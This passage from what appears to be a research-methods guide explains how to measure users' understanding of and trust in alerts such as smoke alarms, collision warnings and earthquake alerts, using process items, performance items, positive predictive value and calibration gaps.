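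Liu and colleagues describe a similar confusion about an automated car. Their test car stopped for pedestrians and displayed a Japanese message meaning "not moving". They suggest that a pedestrian might think the car had broken down and needed help. This pedestrian would have read the message correctly but be wrong about what triggered it, and asking whether the message was clear would not reveal the mistake.

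### Wording the question

A researcher can measure process with this single item:

> I understand what sets this alarm off.
>
> 1 = strongly disagree, 4 = neither agree nor disagree, 7 = strongly agree

A researcher can adapt the statement to a different alert by changing the name, as in "I understand what sets off the collision warning". To ask about one alert soon after it sounded, she can use "I understand what set the alarm off just now". She should not average ratings of the two versions, because an owner may know in general what sets off the alarm but not understand why it went off on a particular occasion.

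The wording "what sets this alarm off" is safer than "why this alarm sounds", because an owner could agree that she understands why it sounds just from knowing its purpose, which is to warn her of fire. The item also leaves out whether the user thinks the alarm works sensibly, since an owner who doubts its design can say so when she rates performance.

Other wordings that look similar are weaker:

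- **"This alarm is easy to understand."** Most people will think of the noise and what it means. Nearly all of them will agree, including those who have no idea what sets the alarm off.
- **"I understand the design principles and mechanisms of this alarm."** The trust scale by Cui and colleagues includes a statement like this. It suits an engineer judging a complicated system, but it asks too much about a simple alert. An owner who knows that smoke, burnt toast and steam all set off her alarm might disagree because she cannot describe the sensor.
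- **"I can predict when this alarm will sound."** An owner who understands the alarm perfectly may disagree because fires are unpredictable. One who has noticed only that it sounds on Sundays may agree.

Small changes in wording may matter in practice. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced railway signallers in the United Kingdom who worked with ARS, a system that sets train routes automatically. The signallers could step in whenever they disagreed with it. They rated 19 statements about the system, three of which concerned understanding, on a five-point scale.

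Balfe and colleagues found that the signallers who intervened least agreed more than those who intervened most with "I understand how ARS works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does". Both differences were statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly on "It is easy to understand what ARS does".

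This is only a hint that the statements measure different things. The comparison was between a group of eight signallers and a group of five. Balfe and colleagues also compared groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, and about three of those 57 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. The study also doesn't show whether signallers intervened less because they understood the system or came to feel they understood it because they intervened less.

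### Chancey's process statements

Eric Chancey's questionnaire has five statements on process that are similar to the single item. Chancey wrote them for an aid that spots tanks, and Zahedi and colleagues adapted them for a robot that moves blocks. The table paraphrases their versions and adapts each one to a smoke alarm.

| Statement about the robot | Version for a smoke alarm | What it would measure |
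|---|---|---|
| I can predict how it does a task, though I may not fully understand its internal processes | I can predict when the alarm will sound, though I may not know how it works inside | Prediction, mixed with an admission of ignorance |
| I will be able to predict its future performance | I can predict how the alarm will behave in future | Prediction, and partly performance |
| I understand why it did the task that way | I understand what set the alarm off | Knowledge of the trigger |
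| It is easy to follow why it did the task that way | It is easy to work out what set the alarm off | Knowledge of the trigger, and how visible the cause was |
| I know how to assess whether it is doing its task well | I know how to check that the alarm is working | Ability to check performance |

The third statement is the best source for a single item. The fourth is a reasonable alternative when a researcher compares alert designs, since a design can make the cause easier or harder to see. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) quotes another version from Chancey's scale, "I understand how the system will help me perform well". It would be a poor choice for an alert because an owner could agree just because she knows the alarm would wake her.

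Some evidence suggests that the process statements in Chancey's scale measure something different from what its other statements measure. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found that performance, process and purpose are distinct factors in the scale. Answers to the statements on one dimension group together in a way that a single trust score would not capture. This finding concerns the full set of statements, so it does not validate a reworded item used alone.

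Zahedi and colleagues tested whether process ratings depend on how a machine does its job. They told 43 people that a robot should put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. About half then watched a video in which it picked up a purple block within easy reach. The others watched it clear away red blocks to get at a purple one underneath. The robot finished the task in both videos. People who saw the direct method gave significantly higher process ratings, but ratings of performance and purpose did not differ significantly between the groups.

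However, people who saw the roundabout method did not lower their process ratings after the video. Zahedi and colleagues point out that even an unwelcome video teaches viewers something about how a robot works, and they call for a questionnaire that separates understanding the process from approving of it. The single item helps because it is only about understanding. Researchers should still expect some odd-looking results. If an alarm stays silent during a gas leak, its owner learns that it does not detect gas, so her process rating may rise while her performance rating falls.

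Process ratings can also fall just because the machine fails. In another of their videos, the robot tried to lift a heavy block, failed and stopped, and viewers lowered their ratings on all three dimensions.

### Equal accuracy, unequal trust

A process question is useful because people's trust in an alert depends on more than whether it is right. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Lees and Lee, which compared two collision warning systems that were right equally often, one with false alarms that drivers could make sense of and one with false alarms that seemed random.

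Sixty-four drivers aged 20 to 35 used a driving simulator, 16 in each of four groups. One group had an accurate warning system, two had faulty systems and one had no system. Half the drivers in each group also did a distracting task. They memorised a three-word phrase, then scrolled through lists on a touch screen to find phrases that partly matched it, and earned a few cents for each answer.

All the drivers faced the same 17 events during a drive of about 27 minutes. Twelve events looked risky but required no response. For example, a large vehicle drifted into the driver's lane and then moved back. In four others, a similar manoeuvre turned dangerous, and the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a crash. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

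All three warning systems sounded for the five dangerous events. The accurate system gave no other alarms, while each faulty system gave 12 more, so 5 of its 17 alarms (29%) were correct. In one faulty system, the extra alarms came with the 12 harmless events, so the driver could see what had caused them. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms. In the other faulty system, the extra alarms came 100 metres before or after a harmless event and seemed random.

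After the drive, participants rated eight statements, such as "I trust the driver support system", from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Lees and Lee left out a statement about self-confidence and averaged the ratings for the other seven.

| Warning system | Alarms for dangerous events | Other alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Mean trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 0 | 100% | 3.3 |
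| Unnecessary alarms | 5 | 12, each with a visible cause | 29% | 3.8 |
| Random alarms | 5 | 12, with no visible cause | 29% | 2.5 |

The type of system had a significant effect on trust (*F*(2, 42) = 5.38, *p* = 0.008). *F* compares differences between groups with differences among drivers in the same group. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an *F* at least this large. Drivers trusted the system with random alarms less than the one with unnecessary alarms (*p* = 0.002) and less than the accurate one (*p* = 0.038). Lees and Lee treat trust in the accurate system and the one with unnecessary alarms as similar, despite the gap between 3.3 and 3.8. Distraction had no significant effect on trust.

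The drivers' behaviour fits these ratings. They braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the random ones. That comparison is a little unfair, because an unnecessary alarm came with a vehicle doing something worrying. The four dangerous events that developed slowly were a better test, because drivers in all three groups heard the same alarm before the same hazard. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than those who had heard random ones, who were more likely to swerve. In the last event, when the parked car pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly.

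Drivers thus trusted the two systems very differently, even though both were equally accurate. Lees and Lee attribute the difference to process. When a driver hears an alarm and sees a car edging into her lane, she learns what the system reacts to, even if she did not need the warning, whereas she learns nothing from a random alarm.

Another possible explanation is that drivers counted all 17 alarms from one faulty system as correct, but only five of the 17 from the other, because Lees and Lee had told them all that the system detected potential threats. In that case, the drivers would have seen a difference in performance between the two systems. The trust questionnaire cannot show which explanation is right because it measured trust in general and gave no separate score for process.

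Separate questions about performance and process could have helped test Lees and Lee's explanation. It would look right if drivers had rated the two faulty systems about equally on performance but very differently on process. If the performance ratings had differed just as much, drivers might simply have found the unnecessary alarms useful. The experiment supports asking about process separately, though it does not prove that understanding caused the difference.

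The experiment also has limits that Lees and Lee acknowledge. It had so few drivers in each group that it could detect only large effects. The random alarms always came near an event, so they were not completely random. Some drivers may have found a pattern in them, which would have narrowed the gap in trust.

Chancey's own research did use separate ratings. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), 88 people worked on a flight simulation while responding to an alarm system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Process ratings helped explain the link between the false alarm rate and reliance, and purpose ratings helped explain the link between the false alarm rate and compliance. Both results appeared only in the high-risk group, so a process question may reveal less in a laboratory task where little is at stake.

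### Explaining an alert to its users

If the process question works, ratings should rise when someone explains the alert. Liu and colleagues' study of the car with the "not moving" message comes close to testing this. Thirty-two people aged 23 to 68 crossed a lane in an underground car park in Japan as the car approached. The car seemed to drive itself, but a driver sat hidden behind mirror film.

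Each person crossed 20 times, five times in each of four situations. First they met a car with a visible driver, who waved them across. Then they met the automated car without a display, and after that the automated car with its message. Before the last five crossings, the researchers gave them a written explanation of the message and demonstrated it. The message appears when the car has detected a pedestrian and stopped, and it means that the car will not move. After the pedestrian has crossed, the message blinks twice, which means that the car is about to leave.

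After every crossing, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two were about understanding and prediction: "Was it easy to understand the driving intention of the car?" and "Was it easy to predict the behavior of the car?" The other four were about danger, trust, relief and hesitation. The table shows how often participants strongly agreed with the first two.

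| Situation | Easy to understand | Easy to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Visible driver who waved | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Automated car, no display | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| Automated car with display, before the explanation | 54.4% | 42.5% |
| Automated car with display, after the explanation | 66.3% | 60.6% |

Before the explanation, participants found it easier to understand the car's intention than to predict its next move, probably because the words "not moving" describe what the car is doing but not how long it will wait. After the explanation, the share of participants who strongly agreed rose by about 12 percentage points for understanding and 18 for prediction.

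These percentages count each crossing separately, but five crossings by the same person are not independent. *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI* (Liu and Hirayama, 2023) reports a fuller analysis of the experiment that compares people instead of crossings. The increases in understanding (*p* = 0.037) and prediction (*p* = 0.005) were still significant. Trust also rose, but not significantly (*p* = 0.132), so a researcher who had asked only about trust might have concluded that the explanation had no effect.

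The explanation may not account for all of the improvement in understanding, because it always came before the last five crossings. By then participants had crossed in front of the car 15 times, including five times with the display, and practice alone could have made the display easier to understand. A second group that kept crossing without an explanation would have shown how much practice contributed.

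Neither question is quite the process question for an alert. "Driving intention" is about the car's planned actions, whereas a process item for the display would be "I understand what makes this message appear". In the explanation itself, however, Liu and Hirayama classed the meaning of the message as help with understanding, and the conditions in which it appears as help with predicting what the car will do.

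### When people overestimate their understanding

Liu and colleagues checked that participants had understood the explanation before going on, but the ratings measure only how easy the car felt to understand. With a simple alert, people can easily feel they understand more than they do.

One reason users may overestimate their understanding of an alert is that its message is so simple. An owner who has known the sound of a smoke alarm since childhood may assume she also knows what sets it off. She gets few chances to discover a mistake. If she wrongly believes that her alarm detects carbon monoxide, she will see no evidence against this until there is a leak. When the alarm does sound, she may settle on the first plausible cause. For example, if steam from the shower sets it off while the oven is hot, she may blame the oven and feel that she understands the alarm better than before.

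Research suggests that gaps in drivers' knowledge are common. *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2008 survey in which about 70% of owners of adaptive cruise control did not understand warnings about its limitations, and a finding that about 40% of vehicle users had not read the owner's manual. These figures don't show whether drivers were aware of what they didn't know.

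Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how to test knowledge directly, using statements that, unlike the process item, have a right answer. Eighteen people used a partly automated car in a simulator. The car's system could recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic pylons. For one of the two groups, a display drew a box around each object the system recognised. Participants rated statements such as "The system can recognize motorcycle" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

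Before driving, the two groups gave similar answers. After two drives, they differed significantly on whether the system could recognise motorcycles, and the display group strongly disagreed that it could recognise objects other than vehicles. Yet the groups did not differ significantly on "The system is reliable". With only 18 participants, the study could have missed a real difference in that rating. Still, the result suggests that people's knowledge of a system can change without much change in their overall opinion of it.

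### Adding a short test

A researcher can follow the process item with a short test to check whether users understand the alert as well as they think they do. She describes several situations and asks users whether the alert would sound in each. Users do not have to predict when a fire will happen, because she gives them the situation.

The researcher needs to know the right answers for the alarm in the study. The manual will provide some of them, and she can find others by safely testing the alarm herself. If an alarm sometimes reacts to steam and sometimes doesn't, she should describe the situation more exactly or leave it out. About half the situations should set the alarm off, because otherwise someone who answers "yes" every time could get a high score without knowing anything about the alarm.

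Here is such a test for a hallway smoke alarm, with answers from an owner who rated "I understand what sets this alarm off" 6 out of 7.

| Situation | Would it sound? | Owner's answer | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast burns and the smoke reaches the alarm | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A sofa smoulders without flames and the smoke reaches the alarm | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Thick steam from the shower drifts into the alarm | Yes | No | 0 |
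| Someone blows out several candles just below the alarm | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A faulty boiler fills the hallway with carbon monoxide | No | Yes | 0 |
| Cooking gas leaks from an unlit hob | No | Yes | 0 |
| The oven makes the hallway warm but produces no smoke | No | No | 1 |
| A fire starts in a sealed garage and no smoke reaches the alarm | No | Yes | 0 |

She scores 4 out of 8, the average score from guessing, so she was much too confident when she gave a rating of 6. A score of 7 would have been good evidence of some knowledge, because a guesser would get seven or more right only about 3.5% of the time.

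Her mistakes also differ in importance. She does not expect steam to set off the alarm, so an alarm after a shower may puzzle her. But she expects a warning in three situations where the alarm would stay silent, and two of them involve dangerous gases. The researcher should report the two kinds of mistake separately, because two owners with the same number of mistakes can face very different risks.

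Suppose a neighbour rates his understanding at 3 but scores 7 on the test. He knows more than he thinks, so an explanation might raise his rating without teaching him much. From the ratings alone, the researcher would conclude that the owner needed less help than the neighbour. The test score alone would not show that the owner is confident in her mistakes, which may make her less likely to read the manual or buy a carbon monoxide alarm.

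The researcher can decide beforehand what counts as a high rating and a low score, then look for people who have both. Subtracting the score from the rating would be a mistake, because a 6 on an agreement scale does not mean that someone claims to know six-sevenths of the answers.

A researcher may also let people answer "not sure". This answer earns no point, but she should count it separately from a wrong one, because an owner who is unsure whether her alarm detects carbon monoxide has a reason to find out that an owner who wrongly answers "yes" lacks.

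The rating should come before the test. A list that mentions carbon monoxide and cooking gas may make people notice how little they know and lower their ratings. For the same reason, a researcher who asks the process question after every trial should save the test until the end. If she needs to test people both before and after an explanation, she should prepare two lists of similar difficulty and give half the participants each list first.

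## Measuring what users expect of the alert's performance

An owner who knows exactly what sets off her smoke alarm may still expect little of it. The performance question asks about that expectation, meaning how well she thinks the alarm will work in future. A researcher can measure it with this single item:

> I expect this alarm to work reliably from now on.
>
> 1 = strongly disagree, 4 = neither agree nor disagree, 7 = strongly agree

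The item mentions the future because people can also take performance to mean a track record. Cui and colleagues describe Lee and See's performance dimension as what a system does now or did in the past. A track record is evidence for an expectation, but the two can differ. An owner whose alarm went off whenever she made toast last year may expect better now that she has moved it away from the kitchen. Another owner may agree that her alarm "has worked well so far" only because she has never had a fire.

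Liking an alarm is also different from expecting it to work. *Missing Pieces* quotes two statements from an older scale, "I can rely on the system to function properly" and "I like using the system for decision making". An owner can hate her alarm's shriek and still expect it to wake her in a fire, so she would agree with the first kind of statement and disagree with the second. The same scale has an item on whether a system's advice is as good as a highly competent person's. That comparison makes little sense for a smoke alarm, since nobody stays up all night to check for smoke.

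### Asking for a number

A researcher can also ask for a frequency:

> Think of the next ten times this alarm sounds. How many of those times will there be a real danger?

Answers to this version can be checked against the alert's actual performance. If about two in ten alerts point to a real danger, an owner who answers 8 expects too much. A rating of 6 can't be checked this way because the scale doesn't define what level of reliability a 6 stands for.

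The rating is still needed alongside the number, because the number measures a belief, and in Lee and See's account beliefs shape trust but are not the same as trust. An owner who expects eight of the next ten alarms to be false may still give the alarm a 7, because she would rather put up with eight false alarms than sleep through one fire. The frequency question also doesn't cover fires that the alarm misses.

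The rating is therefore better for comparing designs or following the same people over many trials. The frequency question is better for showing whether people expect too much or too little. A researcher who uses both should ask for the rating first, because counting false alarms may lower the rating.

The researcher also has to define "a real danger". Sociologists who surveyed Americans about tornado warnings found that people differed widely in what they called a false alarm. For a smoke alarm, a real danger could mean a fire, or something that would have become one if nobody had stepped in. A forgotten pan that is just starting to smoke would then count, but steam from the shower would not.

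### Hit rate, false alarm rate and positive predictive value

Two rates describe how well an alert distinguishes hazards from harmless situations. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real hazards for which it sounds. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of harmless situations in which it sounds. Designers can usually raise the hit rate by making the alert more sensitive, but this also raises the false alarm rate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that practical constraints make perfect detection hard even with good sensors.

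Neither figure tells the owner how likely a fire is when her alarm sounds. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of alerts that point to a real hazard. It also depends on *b*, the share of situations that are hazards:

PPV = *H*·*b* / (*H*·*b* + *F*·(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all situations in which there is a hazard and the alert sounds. The denominator is that share plus the share of situations in which the alert sounds without a hazard.

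Suppose two smoke alarms each have a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. One is in a home, where 1% of the situations that might set it off are fires. The other is in a workshop where people cut hot metal, and 20% of such situations there are fires. The table shows how each alarm performs over 10,000 situations.

| | Home (*b* = 0.01) | Workshop (*b* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 100 | 2,000 |
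| Fires for which the alarm sounds | 95 | 1,900 |
| Fires for which it stays silent | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are right (PPV) | 95 of 590, or 16% | 1,900 of 2,300, or 83% |
| Share of silences that are safe | 9,405 of 9,410, or 99.95% | 7,600 of 7,700, or 98.7% |

At home, the alarm goes off by mistake in only 5% of harmless situations, but there are so many of these situations that it produces 495 false alarms, five for every correct one.

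The term "false alarm rate" is confusing because some people use it to mean the share of alerts that are false. By that definition, the home alarm's rate would be 84%, not 5%. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* gives a "false positive rate" of 1% for an earthquake warning system, but the formula divides false alerts by all alerts, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system would sound when the ground is still.

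### Why the same alert can get very different ratings

If both answered the frequency question correctly, the householder would say 2 and the workshop manager would say 8. Their ratings would probably differ too, even though the two alarms are identical. A manufacturer who saw only the ratings might conclude that the workshop had received a better batch.

Even two neighbours with similar homes can, by chance, hear different numbers of correct alerts. If the PPV is 16% and each owner has heard five alerts, about 42% of owners will never have heard a correct one, while nearly one in five will have heard at least two. Both groups would be judging the alarm sensibly from what they had heard.

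For a similar reason, ratings from a laboratory may not carry over to daily life. Experimenters make hazards common so that participants meet enough of them in an hour. If half of all situations were hazards, the same alarm would be right 95% of the time. Participants could reasonably rate it highly and then be disappointed by it at home.

People may also disagree about which alerts were right, as the drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment may have. Defining "a real danger" removes some of this disagreement from answers about frequency, but an owner rating whether her alarm works "reliably" still decides for herself what "reliably" means.

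### Two expectations in one rating

A reliable alarm sounds when there is a fire and stays silent when there isn't. An owner may trust her alarm to do one but not the other. If she gives it a 4, she may be tired of false alarms from toast or afraid that it will miss a fire. These problems need opposite remedies, because a less sensitive alarm would sound less often for toast but miss more fires.

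The two expectations should also affect different behaviour. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance (acting when the alert sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) that a rational user's compliance would depend only on the PPV, and her reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are safe.

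Real users do not separate the two so clearly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that sometimes sounded when the gauge was safe, and one had an alarm that sometimes stayed silent when it was not. Dixon and colleagues told the participants which kind of mistake to expect.

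| Alarm | Failures it signalled | False alarms | PPV | NPV | Mean time to respond to a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s |

Both faulty alarms were right in 48 of the 80 trials. People responded to the miss-prone alarm as fast as to the perfect one, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms made people slower to respond, as one would expect, but they also reduced reliance. When the alarm prone to false alarms stayed silent, the gauge was always fine. Yet in those trials its users kept the target centred less well than users of the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these users were still checking the gauge.

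Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with an alert that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. In the blocks with the alert, a cue appeared before each image, red to signal that it contained a 3 and green to signal that it didn't. When the green cues were right 90% of the time, participants relied on them if 95% of the red cues were right, but not at all if only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not affect how much participants complied with the red ones.

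Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that when people decide whether to trust a silent system, they consider how likely it is to detect a real problem. But with the settings used in their study, the system with 75% correct red cues detected about 92% of the targets, and the one with 95% correct red cues detected about 89%. Participants therefore stopped relying on the green cues of the system that missed slightly fewer targets. It seems more likely that the false alarms gave them a poor opinion of the whole system.

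Not every experiment shows this spillover. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) report that in Chancey's flight simulation with 88 people, false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance. Trust ratings helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence suggested that they did not explain the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. A researcher who asks about alerts and silence separately should therefore report two expectations about one alarm and leave open whether two kinds of trust underlie them.

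### When to ask two questions

A researcher who wants to separate the expectations can replace the general item with two:

> When this alarm sounds, I expect there to be a real danger.
>
> When there is a real danger, I expect this alarm to sound.

The first item corresponds to the PPV and the second to the hit rate. An item such as "When this alarm is silent, I expect to be safe" would hardly separate good alarms from bad ones, although it seems to match reliance more closely. In the home with few fires, 99.95% of silences are safe if the alarm misses 5% of fires, and 99.5% are safe if it misses half. Because fires are rare, owners of both alarms could strongly agree with the item.

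Two questions are worth the extra time when the study compares more and less sensitive versions of an alert, because the more sensitive version may score higher on one item and lower on the other while the general rating stays the same. They are also useful when the researcher records what people do both after an alert and during silence. If she only wants to know whether users think better of a new alarm than an old one, the general item is enough. An item about one expectation should not replace the general one. For example, "I can count on this alarm to sound when there is a fire" does not measure whether users expect the alarm to go off when they burn toast.

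### Missed alarms and false alarms

A general rating also depends on which mistakes users mind more. Abe and colleagues compared false alarms with missed alarms in a driving simulator. Drivers followed another car at 80 km/h in 15 trials of about three minutes, and the car in front braked hard once in each trial. In trials 7 to 9, the collision warning gave false alarms for eight drivers and failed to sound for nine others. It worked correctly in the other trials. Drivers rated their trust on a 10-point scale.

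Trust fell during the false alarms and did not fully recover in the last six trials, although the warning was working again. Missing alarms lowered trust more than false ones. Drivers had come to depend on the warning so much that they braked later when it failed to sound than when the car had no warning system.

The evidence that misses reduce trust more than false alarms do is weak. The two groups were small and consisted of different people, all employees of the institute that owned the simulator. The test result that Abe and colleagues report for the comparison is probably a misprint. It is identical to the one they report for the fall in trust after false alarms, and it fits the 120 ratings from the eight drivers in the false-alarm experiment, not the 255 from all 17 drivers. The only remaining evidence for the difference is the average ratings on their graph.

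The direction is still plausible, because a missing alarm left the driver close behind a car that was braking hard, while a false one led at worst to unnecessary braking. The direction might be reversed where a false alarm empties a hospital ward at night. Dixon and colleagues found false alarms more damaging than misses, but they measured how well people did the task and did not ask for trust ratings. The mistake that most harms people's work is not necessarily the one that most lowers their trust ratings.

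### Graded alarms

A simple alert gives the same message whether its evidence is strong or weak. A graded alarm has at least two levels, such as an amber warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a likely one. In one laboratory experiment comparing the two types, 60 people did sums for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers for faults.

Both systems flagged 68 of every 100 containers. The on/off system gave a red alarm for all 68. The graded system gave a red alarm for 16, of which 14 were faulty, and an amber warning for the other 52. Participants marked their trust on a line that the researchers scored from 0 to 100, and they trusted the graded system significantly more (*p* = 0.003).

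Participants who could not inspect a container themselves acted on 99% of the graded system's red alarms and 31% of its amber warnings, compared with about two-thirds of the on/off alarms. They also made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system, so their higher trust was at least partly deserved. They may also have trusted it more because an amber warning indicates only a possible fault, so users need not count it as a mistake when the container turns out to be fine.

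The same sensor can therefore receive different ratings depending on how definite its message is. Researchers who ask the frequency question about a graded alarm should ask it once for each level, because red and amber alerts have different PPVs. They should also give every group the same chance to check alerts. Trust in both systems was higher when participants could inspect the containers, although the inspections did not change how often either system was right.

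### Alerts that come too late

An accurate alert can still be useless if it comes too late. Warnings for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off the Turkish coast in April 2025 show how much timing matters to users. Google's system, which detects shaking with the motion sensors in Android phones, alerted more than 16 million people. The alert included a short survey.

In the survey, people's trust rose or fell with the timing of the alert. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* reports the strength of this link as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.21 for timing and only 0.04 for whether and how strongly people felt shaking. People who felt nothing lost trust more often than expected, but with almost 50,000 answers, even a very weak association is statistically significant. An alert without noticeable shaking seems to have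 done little damage to trust, at least among people who chose to answer a survey from the company that sent the alert.

The survey asked whether people would trust the alert more or less in future. This question measures change, so the answer depends on how much a person already trusted the alert. Someone who trusted it completely could not trust it more. The question therefore cannot replace the performance item, which measures what people expect now.

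*Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* used a language model to classify 511 posts about the same earthquake on the social network X. Users tended to describe alerts that came during or after the shaking as inaccurate, regardless of the information in the alert. The study concludes that users equate accuracy with timeliness. However, the researchers checked the classifications by hand and found that most posts in the "after shaking" group were about alerts that never arrived. The result therefore mixes complaints about late alerts with complaints about missing ones.

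Timing matters for car warnings too. Abe (2005), in *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems*, found that early alarms earned more trust than later ones, and that trust fell when an alarm came at a different moment from the one drivers expected. For any alert that gives people time to act, the frequency question should include timing:

> Of the next ten times this alert sounds, how many times will there be a real danger and enough time to act?

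The researcher also has to say which alert she means. Android sends a "Be Aware" message for weak shaking and a much louder "Take Action" message for stronger shaking. By Google's calculation, the "Be Aware" message reached areas containing 90% of its intended recipients before the shaking did. The "Take Action" message missed 99% of the roughly 8 million people who should have received it and reached the rest too late. A single rating of "earthquake alerts" would combine a message that worked well with one that failed almost completely.

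### Comparing expectations with the facts

The frequency question lets a researcher measure calibration, or how closely trust matches what the system can do. She divides the answer by ten and subtracts the true PPV:

calibration gap = answer / 10 − PPV

A positive gap means the user expects too much of the alerts (overtrust), and a negative gap means the user expects too little (distrust). Suppose the householder and the workshop manager both answer 6. Her gap is 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44, so she expects over four more correct alerts in every ten than she gets. His gap is 0.60 − 0.83 = −0.23, so he expects about two fewer than he gets.

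The researcher can find the true PPV without *H*, *F* or *b* by keeping a log of alerts and counting how many were right, by the definition of "right" that she gave users. The log has to be long enough to give a useful estimate. If 16 of 100 alerts were right, the long-run share could plausibly be between about 10% and 24%. A single home may not produce 100 alerts in a decade, so she may have to combine logs from similar homes. In an experiment she sets the PPV herself, but she should tell participants that the alarm will keep working as it has, because they may otherwise reasonably expect its performance to change.

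She should compare the answer with the long-run PPV, not with the results of the next ten alerts. When the PPV is 16%, there is a 17% chance that none of the next ten will be correct, and an owner who answered 2 would still be well calibrated. Because people answer in whole numbers, a gap of up to 0.05 may be due to rounding. If correct alerts are very rare, asking about the next 100 is better.

The choice of facts can matter as much as the length of the log. Of the 67,056 people who told Google when their earthquake alert came, 50.5% said it came before the shaking. Google's figure of 90% covers everyone living in the affected area and comes from calculated arrival times. The two figures describe different groups of people, so both can be correct. But a user who expects half of all alerts to come in time would look well calibrated against the 50.5% figure and far too pessimistic against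 the 90% figure.

The PPV does not account for missed hazards. To measure calibration for these, the researcher can ask, "If there were ten fires in your home, for how many would this alarm sound in time?" She then divides the answer by ten and subtracts the alarm's hit rate. Households seldom have enough fires to estimate the hit rate, so she will need figures from controlled tests.

A group's average gap can hide large errors. If an alert is right half the time and two users answer 1 and 9, their average gap is zero, although each is wrong by 0.4. The researcher should also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which is 0.4 here.

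Studies have found that people expect too little of some aids and warnings and too much of others. Johnson, in *Type of automation failure*, found that people often thought automated decision aids were less reliable than they really were. In four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, people thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they really were. One reason for the difference may be that participants in an experiment tend to see the aid's mistakes, while people who shelter from a tornado may never learn whether one touched down nearby.

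In the tornado surveys, people's estimates of how often warnings were false also had no correlation with the actual figures for their counties. This is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, and it can occur even when the average gap between estimates and actual figures is near zero. A researcher with data from several sites can check for it by plotting each site's average answer against its PPV to see whether the answers rise with PPV.

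## When one question is enough and when a longer scale is needed

The process and performance items each use one statement. A multi-item scale combines the answers to several statements about the same dimension. It takes longer to complete but reduces random error. Many researchers accept the extra error and ask only one or two questions. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines. Researchers measured trust with a single question in 12.6% of them and with two in another 12.0%.

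### What a single question saves

A single question mainly saves time, and it saves more with each repetition. In the collision warning study by Abe and colleagues, each driver gave one rating in each of 15 trials. With the 12-statement survey by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, each driver would have had to give 180 answers instead of 15.

Long questionnaires also interrupt the task. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that answering the Jian survey's 12 statements may influence how people interact with a system, so researchers usually save it for the end of a task. A survey given then can't show when trust fell. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes a study in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control used it on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Jian survey rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Twelve statements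 are manageable once per drive, but measuring how one false alarm affects trust requires something shorter.

A longer questionnaire can also raise doubts that people didn't have before. Razin and Feigh warn that questions about deception can arouse suspicion. The first statement in the Jian survey is "The system is deceptive", and an owner who has never doubted her smoke alarm may wonder why she is being asked about deception.

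Marketing research suggests when one question is likely to work. Lars Bergkvist and John Rossiter argued in 2007 that one question is enough if nearly everyone understands the thing being rated and the quality it is rated on in the same way. In their data, single questions about advertisements and brands predicted answers to other questions as well as longer scales did. In 2012 Adamantios Diamantopoulos and colleagues found that this result varied a lot depending on what was rated, and that in simulations longer scales predicted better under most realistic conditions.

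A smoke alarm meets Bergkvist and Rossiter's condition better than most systems, because a question about what sets it off leaves little room for interpretation. But in the statement "I trust artificial intelligence", the term "artificial intelligence" could refer to a chatbot, a driverless car or the companies that make them.

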